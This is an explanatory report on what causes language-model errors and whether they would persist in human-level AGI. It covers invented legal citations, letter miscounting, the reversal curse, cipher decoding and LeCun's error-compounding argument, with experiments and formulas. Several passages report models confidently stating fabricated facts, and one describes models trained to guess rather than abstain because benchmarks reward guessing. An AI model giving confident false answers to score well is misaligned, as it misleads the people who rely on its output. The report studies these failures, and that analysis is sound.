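# Whether the errors of current language models come from their architecture or would persist in human-level artificial general intelligence

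## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false or badly reasoned. Researchers agree on this but disagree about what causes the errors and whether a future system with the general abilities of a person (human-level artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would make the same mistakes.

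*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a typical mistake. In February 2026, a federal judge in a New York trademark case found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. AI software had made them up. The lawyer said that he had found the cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and the judge eventually entered a default judgment against his client. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, had 1,600 examples of such filings from 35 countries.

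In this story, the software produced citations to sources that don't exist, and a lawyer filed them without reading them. Whether a machine as capable as the lawyer would have made either mistake depends on what caused the first one, and understanding that cause requires some knowledge of how the software works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

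This loop is called autoregressive generation. If x is the user's question and g is the step that produces one token, the first token of the answer is g(x), the second is g applied to x with the first token appended, and so on. Each token therefore becomes part of the input for all later tokens. The basic loop cannot go back and delete a bad token, although the model may write a correction later.

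In most current systems, the network that computes the probabilities is a transformer. It builds the internal representation of each token using the representations of the tokens before it, with weights that it computes anew for each text. The *architecture* of a language model usually means the structure of its computation, which here is the transformer together with the token-by-token loop. It does not include the training data, the training objective or the scoring that developers use to compare models.

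Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to that text. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts, where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to text x. The penalty is large when the model assigns a low probability to a text that occurs in the data. The formula does not measure truth, so a myth counts as much as an equally common fact. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

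Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. People or other programs rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the network to make highly rated answers more likely. Some post-training rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. Developers have used this method to make reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and goes through it letter by letter. These steps are also tokens, generated by the same loop as the final answer. A reasoning model may therefore have the same architecture as an ordinary one but differ in its training and in how much computation it uses for an answer.

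A language model's *calibration* is how closely its confidence, whether stated in words or implied by its probabilities, matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she announced a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated in a weak sense, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

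*Abstention* means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Calibration makes sensible abstention possible, because a calibrated model is likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. But calibration doesn't guarantee abstention, since a model can assign a low probability to every available answer and still give one of them.

### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The invented court cases are also hallucinations.

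A *reasoning error* is a wrong conclusion drawn from information that was available and sufficient. For example, a model makes a reasoning error if it answers that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers, because the question contains everything needed to answer it correctly. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK looks like the same sort of failure, though Kalai and colleagues list it as an "intrinsic" hallucination, their term for output that contradicts the user's prompt. It is a borderline case because the model receives the word as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter, so one can argue about whether the spelling was "available".

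Courts have had to draw a similar distinction. In a 2026 ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the citation led to something else with no bearing on the point. He excluded wrong page numbers and real cases whose holdings the brief had completely misdescribed, though he called those misdescribed citations grossly misleading.

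That last group shows why errors need to be distinguished by cause as well as by appearance. A model without access to the text of a decision may fill in a likely-sounding holding, which is a hallucination. If the model had the whole decision in its input and still got the holding backwards, it made a reasoning error, though the sentence in the brief could be identical. A search tool that supplies the missing text might prevent the hallucination but would not fix the reasoning error. A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, which is why *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, in IEEE Spectrum, treats flaws in how a model reaches its conclusions as a separate and more pernicious problem.

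Some writers dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind that perceives things that aren't there. One alternative is *confabulation*, the psychologists' term for a false memory or explanation that a person gives without intending to deceive. An article from the United Nations University proposes "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication", on the grounds that the phenomenon is "a predictable failure mode of a specific technical architecture". That may be right, but it is one of the possible answers to this report's question, and choosing a term doesn't show that it is correct.

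### What "human-level" leaves open

Human-level AGI means a system that does about as well as people across the full range of intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it more exactly as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the test batteries psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent.

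This definition sets a standard of performance and places no condition on the mechanism. A system that met it might be a bigger transformer with better training, a transformer connected to a database and a proof checker, or something nobody has thought of yet. People who argue about the errors of AGI often assume one of these designs without saying so. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, for instance, warns of gaps in the reasoning of an AGI built on language models. Someone who expects AGI to come from a different design could accept that warning and still predict a system without those gaps.

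The choice of definition can also decide part of the question in advance. *A Definition of AGI* tests the ability to avoid confabulation as part of memory retrieval. A system that invented court cases as often as today's chatbots do could hardly get a full score, so this definition rules out a good deal of error. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) instead ties AGI to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. That comes close to requiring error, since a machine that gives the answers a person would naturally give will presumably give some of the wrong ones as well.

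*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, notes that the well-educated-adult standard also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A system might be able to check a citation on request but never do so otherwise. The standard doesn't settle whether such a system is human-level, and the lawyer could also have checked the citations in the brief but didn't.

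### Where the researchers stand

Someone who blames an error on the architecture is predicting that the error should disappear if the architecture changes while the data, objective, scoring and computing effort stay the same. An error that does disappear is an *artifact of the architecture*. Everyday talk about how models are "built" is looser. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the computer scientist Dilek Hakkani-Tür traces hallucination to the models' fundamental construction, then mentions that developers train them to predict what comes next and build them to always produce an answer. Predicting what comes next is an objective, and always producing an answer may owe as much to post-training as to the structure of the network.

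The best-known critics attribute the errors to the models' design. In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, reconstructing which words are likely in a context, and that it cannot reason reliably or check its own output. In his view, some errors would remain even with perfect data. He expects the field to do better eventually, "probably with an AI that is structured differently", which would have a separate place for facts. He also insists that human errors have different causes, but the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton disagrees.

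Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, attributes the errors to generating answers token by token. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent and cannot be repaired later, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the most-cited version of this argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. In seminar slides quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes a related argument about reasoning. It claims that any next-word predictor asked for probabilities will give incoherent ones, so a bettor could offer it a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss.

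Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, instead attribute hallucinations to how models are trained and scored. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has learned the general statistics of language from a finite body of text will get some of them wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain. But most of the popular tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score, and developers who optimise for these tests get models that guess. The analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, though they grant that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. By their account, a new architecture trained and tested the same way would also hallucinate.

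Bastounis and colleagues, who include the mathematician Anders Hansen, argue that the errors have a deeper cause than any design or training method. They regard what they call consistent reasoning as indispensable to AGI. This is the ability, which people usually have, to recognise the same problem in different wordings and give the same correct answer. They claim to prove that any computer program that attempts consistent reasoning and always answers will give wrong but plausible answers infinitely often, even on some problems in basic arithmetic. More memory or computing time wouldn't prevent this, but the program could avoid wrong answers if it were allowed to say "I don't know".

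The last view is that a human-level system with a quite different design would still err, much as people do. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, comes closest to this view. He argues that any learner, human or artificial, has to generalise from limited experience to a world without fixed limits, and that some of its generalisations will be wrong. He regards such errors as a by-product of intelligence. But he does not predict that an AGI's errors will look like ours. He recommends that designers make them intelligible to people, which suggests that he does not expect the resemblance to arise by default.

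"It will err as people do" combines two claims. The first is that the system will be fallible, meaning that it will make some mistakes. The second is that its mistakes will follow the human pattern, meaning that it will give the same sorts of wrong answers to the same kinds of questions as people do. Neither claim gives much support to the other. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described fallibility without the human pattern when he told reporters that models probably hallucinate less than humans do but "in more surprising ways", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. The phrase "human-like fallibility", which Bastounis and colleagues use for their result, does not separate the two claims. Whether designers should want the human pattern is another question, which *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) leaves open for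 most applications.

The answer matters for safety. If the errors come from today's architecture, a redesign could remove them. Otherwise, anyone who hands decisions to a human-level system will need ways to catch its mistakes from the start. Which methods will work also depends on the second claim, because the checks people run on each other's work suit the mistakes people tend to make.

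## Sorting an error by its cause

Researchers can test whether an error comes from the architecture, or from any other suspected cause, by changing only that cause and seeing whether the error goes away. This is hard with language models because a new model usually differs from the last one in its data, training and structure all at once, and retraining a large model to test one explanation is very expensive.

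The usual lists of causes don't help much either. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, groups token-by-token generation, flaws in the architecture, training processes and the rules for picking the next token under "model-related factors". These have to be separated to work out what a redesign would fix. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use a better division, taken from the psychologist John Anderson. They separate the task developers trained the system on (the training objective), the examples it learned from (the data) and the computational tools it had (the architecture).

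Errors can also come from tokenization (how software splits text into tokens before the network receives it), from the amount of computation used for an answer, and from how developers score answers. McCoy and colleagues count tokenization as part of the architecture, but developers can replace the tokenizer and keep the same kind of network, so its effect on errors needs a separate test.

| Possible cause | What to change, with the rest fixed | Counts for it | Counts against it |
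|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | Train the same kind of network on single letters instead of tokens | The error disappears | The error is as common as before |
| Architecture | Train a network with a different structure on the same text, with the same objective and effort | The error disappears | The new network makes the same error as often |
| Training objective | Train the same network on the same text to predict something else, such as missing words in mid-sentence | The error disappears | The error survives the new objective |
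| Data | Add, remove or reorder examples of the fact or task | The error gets rarer as relevant examples get more common | The error rate doesn't follow the examples |
| Computing effort | Let the same trained model write more steps before it answers | Accuracy rises with the extra steps | Extra steps make no difference |
| Scoring | Train the same model with a penalty for wrong answers and none for "I don't know" | Wrong answers turn into abstentions | The model still gives wrong answers with confidence |

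A change that removes an error may not reveal its full cause. An error may require both a certain objective and a certain architecture. If a new objective removes it, the architecture alone was not enough to produce it, but a new architecture might have removed it too. A change can also remove an error without affecting its cause. For example, giving a model a calculator stops its arithmetic mistakes but doesn't change whatever made it bad at arithmetic.

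A system that shares the cause of a current model's error will make that error too. If Kalai and colleagues are right about why models invent birthdays, for example, a new kind of network that learns from the same text will also invent them. A system without that cause may still make the same error for a different reason. To apply this to human-level AGI, we need to identify which of the six causes it would share with today's models.

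### Counting letters

For a while, language models' best-known mistake was saying that "strawberry" has two r's. The popular explanation is the input format. Like DEEPSEEK, the word reaches the network in pieces, typically "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the network must have learned that "raw" contains one and "berry" two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives this explanation for the many mistakes OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) made when counting r's in 7,790 words.

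Papers from 2024 disagree about whether tokenization causes language models to miscount letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* reports that GPT-4 miscounted letters in words of three to ten characters even when it wrote out its steps, and attributes the errors to tokenization. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* finds that most errors involve letters that occur more than once in a word, and attributes them to difficulty with counting. *LLM The Genius Paradox* rejects the tokenization explanation because feeding in words one character at a time didn't help.

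That last experiment is weaker than it looks, because the models had trained only on larger pieces of text and a word split into single letters was an unusual input for them. A fair test would train a network on letters from the start. Still, a model can learn the spelling of words it receives as single tokens, even if it can't always use that knowledge to count letters. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 such words, and it spelled 99.9 percent of them correctly.

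Reasoning models get around this by writing the letters out first. This takes more computation, but it also changes the input format, because the model then reads its own spelled-out word. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) gives an example with the misspelled word "strawberrry". The model lists the letters, finds r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly counts four. A little later it spells out the correctly spelled word "strawberry" and wrongly counts two r's instead of three.

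*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes a standard model that spells out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still answers that the word has two r's. The paper suggests that this is likely due to how the tokenizer splits the word, combined with badly learned reasoning. But the model had already written the letters one by one, so the split can hardly explain the miscount. The model may have repeated a wrong answer from its training data, or it may have failed to add up the letters. One transcript cannot show which explanation is right. That would require testing many words, including some that nobody has discussed online.

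In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on eight small and medium-sized open models. One task was to give the length of a word. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right on 97.7 percent of English words that fit in one token but only 46.2 percent of those that took six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100 and 75 percent, though the two conditions didn't include exactly the same models. The researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Where accuracy differed significantly, it was nearly always higher on the random strings. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, so more of their letters are visible to the model.

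Larni and colleagues conclude that tokenization is responsible. The comparison with random strings supports this, but the figures for English words are harder to interpret because words that take six tokens are also longer and rarer. A one-token word hides all of its letters, yet the models nearly always got those words right, presumably because they are common enough for the models to have learned their lengths well. *CharBench* (2025) found only a weak link between tokenization and counting errors, but a clearer one when the model had to find the letter at a given position.

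Extra reasoning didn't always help either. Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B four worked examples and asked it to recognise palindromes. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when reasoning was turned on. They note that turning reasoning on can also change the prompt format and, for some models, the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

They did not test the largest models. For those, the best evidence is a set of screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). In November 2025, leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly but failed on slight variations, such as a misspelled or made-up word. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on that question. If so, a correct answer to it is now weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. The screenshots can't be used to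 estimate an error rate, because the researchers were looking for failures.

Input format and computing effort both seem to matter here, and nothing in these results points to the transformer in particular as the cause. Larni and colleagues mention ByT5 and CANINE, two transformers that read bytes or characters directly and do better on such tasks. By the persistence test, a human-level system could still miscount if it read in chunks and answered at once, whatever its architecture, but it would not if it wrote the word out and ran a short counting program.

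### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that needs "B is A".

To test this, they made up facts about people who don't exist, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 different ways, trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked it new questions.

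For facts stated with the description first, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the question contained the description. When the question contained the name, it gave the right description 0.1 percent of the time. For facts stated with the name first, it was right 50 percent of the time in the original order and never in reverse. On reversed questions, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Other model sizes, another model family, more data and a question-and-answer format made no real difference.

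Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with made-up facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the training data used, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private people.

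When the prompt contains "A is B", the models can easily reverse it. The reversal curse affects only facts that a model has to recall from training, and an obvious reason is the training objective. Learning to continue "A is" with "B" raises the probability of B given A, but answering the reversed question depends on the probability of A given B, which that sentence never trains.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes the curse in its subtitle as a limitation of transformers. But researchers have greatly reduced it without replacing the transformer. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards but with names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained normally with the same amount of compute. Berglund and colleagues'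 extra data probably failed to help because it never showed the tested facts in the other order.

Changing the training objective also works, but some comparisons change other things too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and zero for Llama. These are separate models, so the objective is only one possible reason for the gap. The researchers then trained Llama itself with a new method, and its accuracy rose by about 70 points. That is better evidence, but the method also lets each word draw on the words after it, which changes the structure of the computation.

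Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, came closer to isolating the cause. They kept the architecture, which reads only from left to right, and changed what can be called either the objective or the data. Each training example gave a fact with some of its words blanked out, followed by the complete fact, which the model learned to produce. Accuracy on reversed questions was 99.5 percent on a simple artificial dataset, 45 percent on made-up celebrities and 16.7 percent on nonsense words. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed near zero.

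The researchers then changed the method so that it never blanked out the first name in a fact, and the model never had to work out A from B. Accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. This is the most convincing result of the series, because the model and the rest of the method stayed the same.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, and it scored 86.4 percent on the celebrities. The difference from 45 percent can't all be attributed to the two-way architecture, because the BERT model had 340 million parameters and the Gemma model had 4 billion, and the two had learned from different data before the experiment.

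Architecture still seems to play some part. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, are less prone to the reversal curse, and people usually credit their training objective. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this can't be the full explanation, because filling the blank in "___ is B" is a different task from filling it in "B is ___". Something must transfer what the model learns from one task to the other.

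They work this out for a model with a single layer. The support that word B at position j gives to answer A at blank i is α(i, j) × Y(A, B), where α(i, j) is the amount of attention from the blank to position j, and Y(A, B) is how strongly B points to A regardless of their positions. Training on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B). The reversed question uses the same number, so the training helps there too if the attention from the blank to B is still high enough, which depends partly on how the network represents positions. Jeon and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in two large diffusion models, though the proof covers only the single-layer model. On this account, the model learns the link from B to A because of its training objective and can use it in both orders because of its structure.

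When Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models trained with the successful methods, "A is B" and "B is A" appeared to be two separate memories. A person who understands the first sentence doesn't need to store the second. So a better objective can stop the wrong answers without giving the model a single, reversible idea of the fact, and people who blame the transformer may really be asking for such an idea. By the persistence test, the curse should carry over to any system that learns facts in only one direction and has nothing that links the two directions. A human-level system could avoid it by training in both directions, or by looking the fact up and putting it in the prompt.

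### Sensitivity to how probable the answer is

Rot-13, a popular shift cipher, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so decoding it requires no judgement about which sentences are likely. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13 messages, it got 51 percent right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 also put reversed lists of words back in order 97 percent of the time when the result was a normal sentence, but 53 percent of the time when it was not.

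When decoding messages, GPT-4 sometimes replaced an unlikely word with a likelier one. One coded message asked whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own". Another mentioned "a very beige responsibility", which GPT-4 changed to "a very big responsibility".

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule. The best answer to an input is the one that maximises P(input | answer) × P(answer), where P(answer) is how common that text is in general. If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, only one answer fits the input, so P(answer) makes no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers seem possible, and the model tends to give the most common one.

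A model's accuracy also depends on how often the task itself occurs in the training data. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32 percent. In a large sample of web text, the phrase "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". For comparison, "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82 and 80 percent). This is good evidence that a task's frequency affects accuracy, although the researchers could not change GPT-4's training data to confirm it.

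The paper's title can mislead readers about the cause of the errors. McCoy and colleagues use "autoregression" to mean the objective of predicting the next word, not the loop that generates text one token at a time. Their experiments changed the tasks and answers but never the loop or the objective, so they can't show that either one causes the errors. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models, not that the models can't produce them.

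A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Its worst result was almost as good as GPT-4's best, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was no smaller than GPT-4's. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

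The effect of task rarity shrank much more. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9 percent) about as well as from the first letters (100 percent). Some of the difference came back on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", the model again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

The comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the improvement or that the architecture caused the remaining effect. OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works, and o1 differs from GPT-4 in both its training and the amount of computation it uses. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect could arise when the model generates its reasoning or when it selects among different lines of reasoning.

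Nobody appears to have published the same test on the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) finds that a method for writing better prompts helps most with the less common cipher shifts. The method also improves the results of some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. This suggests that rare tasks were still a problem for those models, which are well behind the current ones.

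Bayes' rule applies to any system that must choose an answer from incomplete evidence, so a new architecture alone would not remove this error. A human-level system could decode the cipher with a few lines of Python, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, and then the probability of the sentence would no longer matter. But many everyday tasks, such as reading bad handwriting, have no such program. In these tasks, favouring the more probable answer will sometimes lead to mistakes, but it also lets a reader recognise a misspelled word.

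## Testing the two arguments that blame the architecture

Miscounted letters, one-way facts and garbled ciphers each needed a separate diagnosis. Two general arguments, if correct, would make that work unnecessary because they apply to every task. One is that a model that writes token by token is bound to go wrong in long answers. The other is that a transformer does too little computation per token to solve hard problems. LeCun made both arguments in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), where he is more open about the assumptions they require than he is in his slides.

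### Why long answers should go wrong

LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on track. It assumes that each token has the same risk e of taking the answer off track, whatever came before it. The first token is then safe with probability 1 − e, the first two are both safe with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on for all n tokens.

The half-life of an answer, the length at which half of all answers have gone wrong, is the n for which (1 − e)ⁿ equals one half. That is n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e when e is small. If e is 1 percent, the half-life is about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. If e is 0.1 percent, it is about 700 tokens. A 500-token answer with a 1 percent risk per token would be entirely correct only 0.7 percent of the time.

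Nobody disputes the algebra. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* lists the three assumptions behind it: the risk of error is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption", and his later slides, as PPC Land quotes them, also mention it in brackets.

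The risk of hallucination probably varies from token to token. In a sentence that gives somebody's birthday, the model is unlikely to make a mistake before the date. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore sorts tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text. If only 10 tokens in a 500-token answer each carried a 1 percent risk of error, the whole answer would be right about 90 percent of the time.

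Whether errors are independent also matters. If a model writes ten answers of 500 tokens each, and makes 50 errors in one and none in the other nine, its average error rate is 1 percent per token, as in LeCun's example, but 90 percent of its answers contain no errors. When one mistake leads to more, the bad answers get worse, but there are fewer of them for the same average error rate.

The assumption that errors are permanent makes the biggest difference. Suppose instead that a model that has gone off track has a chance r of returning at each step, and let s be the share of time it spends on track in the long run. The probability of leaving the track at each step, s × e, must then balance the probability of returning, (1 − s) × r, so s = r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, s is about 91 percent. The model's chance of being on track settles near this figure within about 50 steps and stays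 there however long the answer gets.

So with the same 1 percent risk, the model has a 0.7 percent chance of never going off track in a 500-token answer, but a 91 percent chance of being on track when it reaches token 500. By then it will have gone wrong four or five times on average. The lower figure matters for a legal brief, because one invented case spoils the brief even if everything after it is true. Rough working can be judged by the higher figure, since crossed-out mistakes do no harm if the last line is right.

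Even a model that is on track 91 percent of the time would give a wrong final answer about one time in eleven, and writing more wouldn't improve that. Raising the chance of recovery, r, to 0.5 would keep the model on track 98 percent of the time.

When Fridman asked whether all the true statements in the training data would pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun switched to a different argument. He said that developers can train a model on the kinds of questions that make up perhaps 80 percent of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous to cover. The model may produce nonsense in response to those, and people have made this happen by adding random characters to a question or swapping a few words into another language. That may be true, but it is an argument about data, and it would apply to any system that learns from examples, whether or not it writes one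 token at a time.

### Whether models recover from their mistakes

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave the open model Llama 3 a false beginning, "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", and let it continue. The model wrote "Wait, no that's not true" and then named Facebook. In other runs, it continued as if Zuckerberg ran Apple. We can't estimate r from a few prompts on a personal blog, but they do show that it isn't zero.

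Reasoning models depend on this ability, since they often write down a wrong idea and then correct it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the writer Gwern with an early version of this objection. In text where a model writes out its reasoning, the error rate falls at some points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that errors only accumulate.

Some evidence also supports LeCun. During ordinary training, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote. When it generates an answer, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and it has had little training in doing that. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured its effect in older language models by comparing the total error over a text with the average error per step. If errors didn't accumulate, the total would equal the average times the number of steps. The paper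 reports that the total grew faster than that. It also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture the problem.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran the most informative experiment on newer models. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps.

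All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting every turn right fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent to produce that drop, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn, so its error rate rose as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 improved when they removed all the mistakes and got worse when they added more. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was clean, but they also did worse if it contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a text full of mistakes with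 another mistake.

Taken alone, this is worse than LeCun's formula, which assumes that e stays the same. But the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when their reasoning mode was on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models without a reasoning mode, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its own answers did not fully remove it.

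These models are still transformers that produce one token at a time, so self-conditioning cannot be a necessary result of that design. They may avoid it because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record before each new turn. Sinha and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they noticed that the reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers, so the models were mostly ignoring old mistakes rather than finding and repairing them.

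In another test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six without writing out their steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally likely to err on each addition, it made a lasting mistake in about one addition in 10,000. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

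Architecture may still affect how often a model makes errors. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with a different kind of layer, did better on this test than some larger models that use only attention. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

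Adding up numbers is also an artificial task. The researchers found self-conditioning in more realistic tests too, in which models acted as agents that searched for information or shopped online. But those tasks give a model many more chances to notice that something has gone wrong, for instance when a program crashes, so evidence about recovery has to come from them as well.

### Failure rates on long tasks

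METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted fairly well with a very simple rule, that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

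The rule also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32 percent, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the estimates were.

He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 percent.

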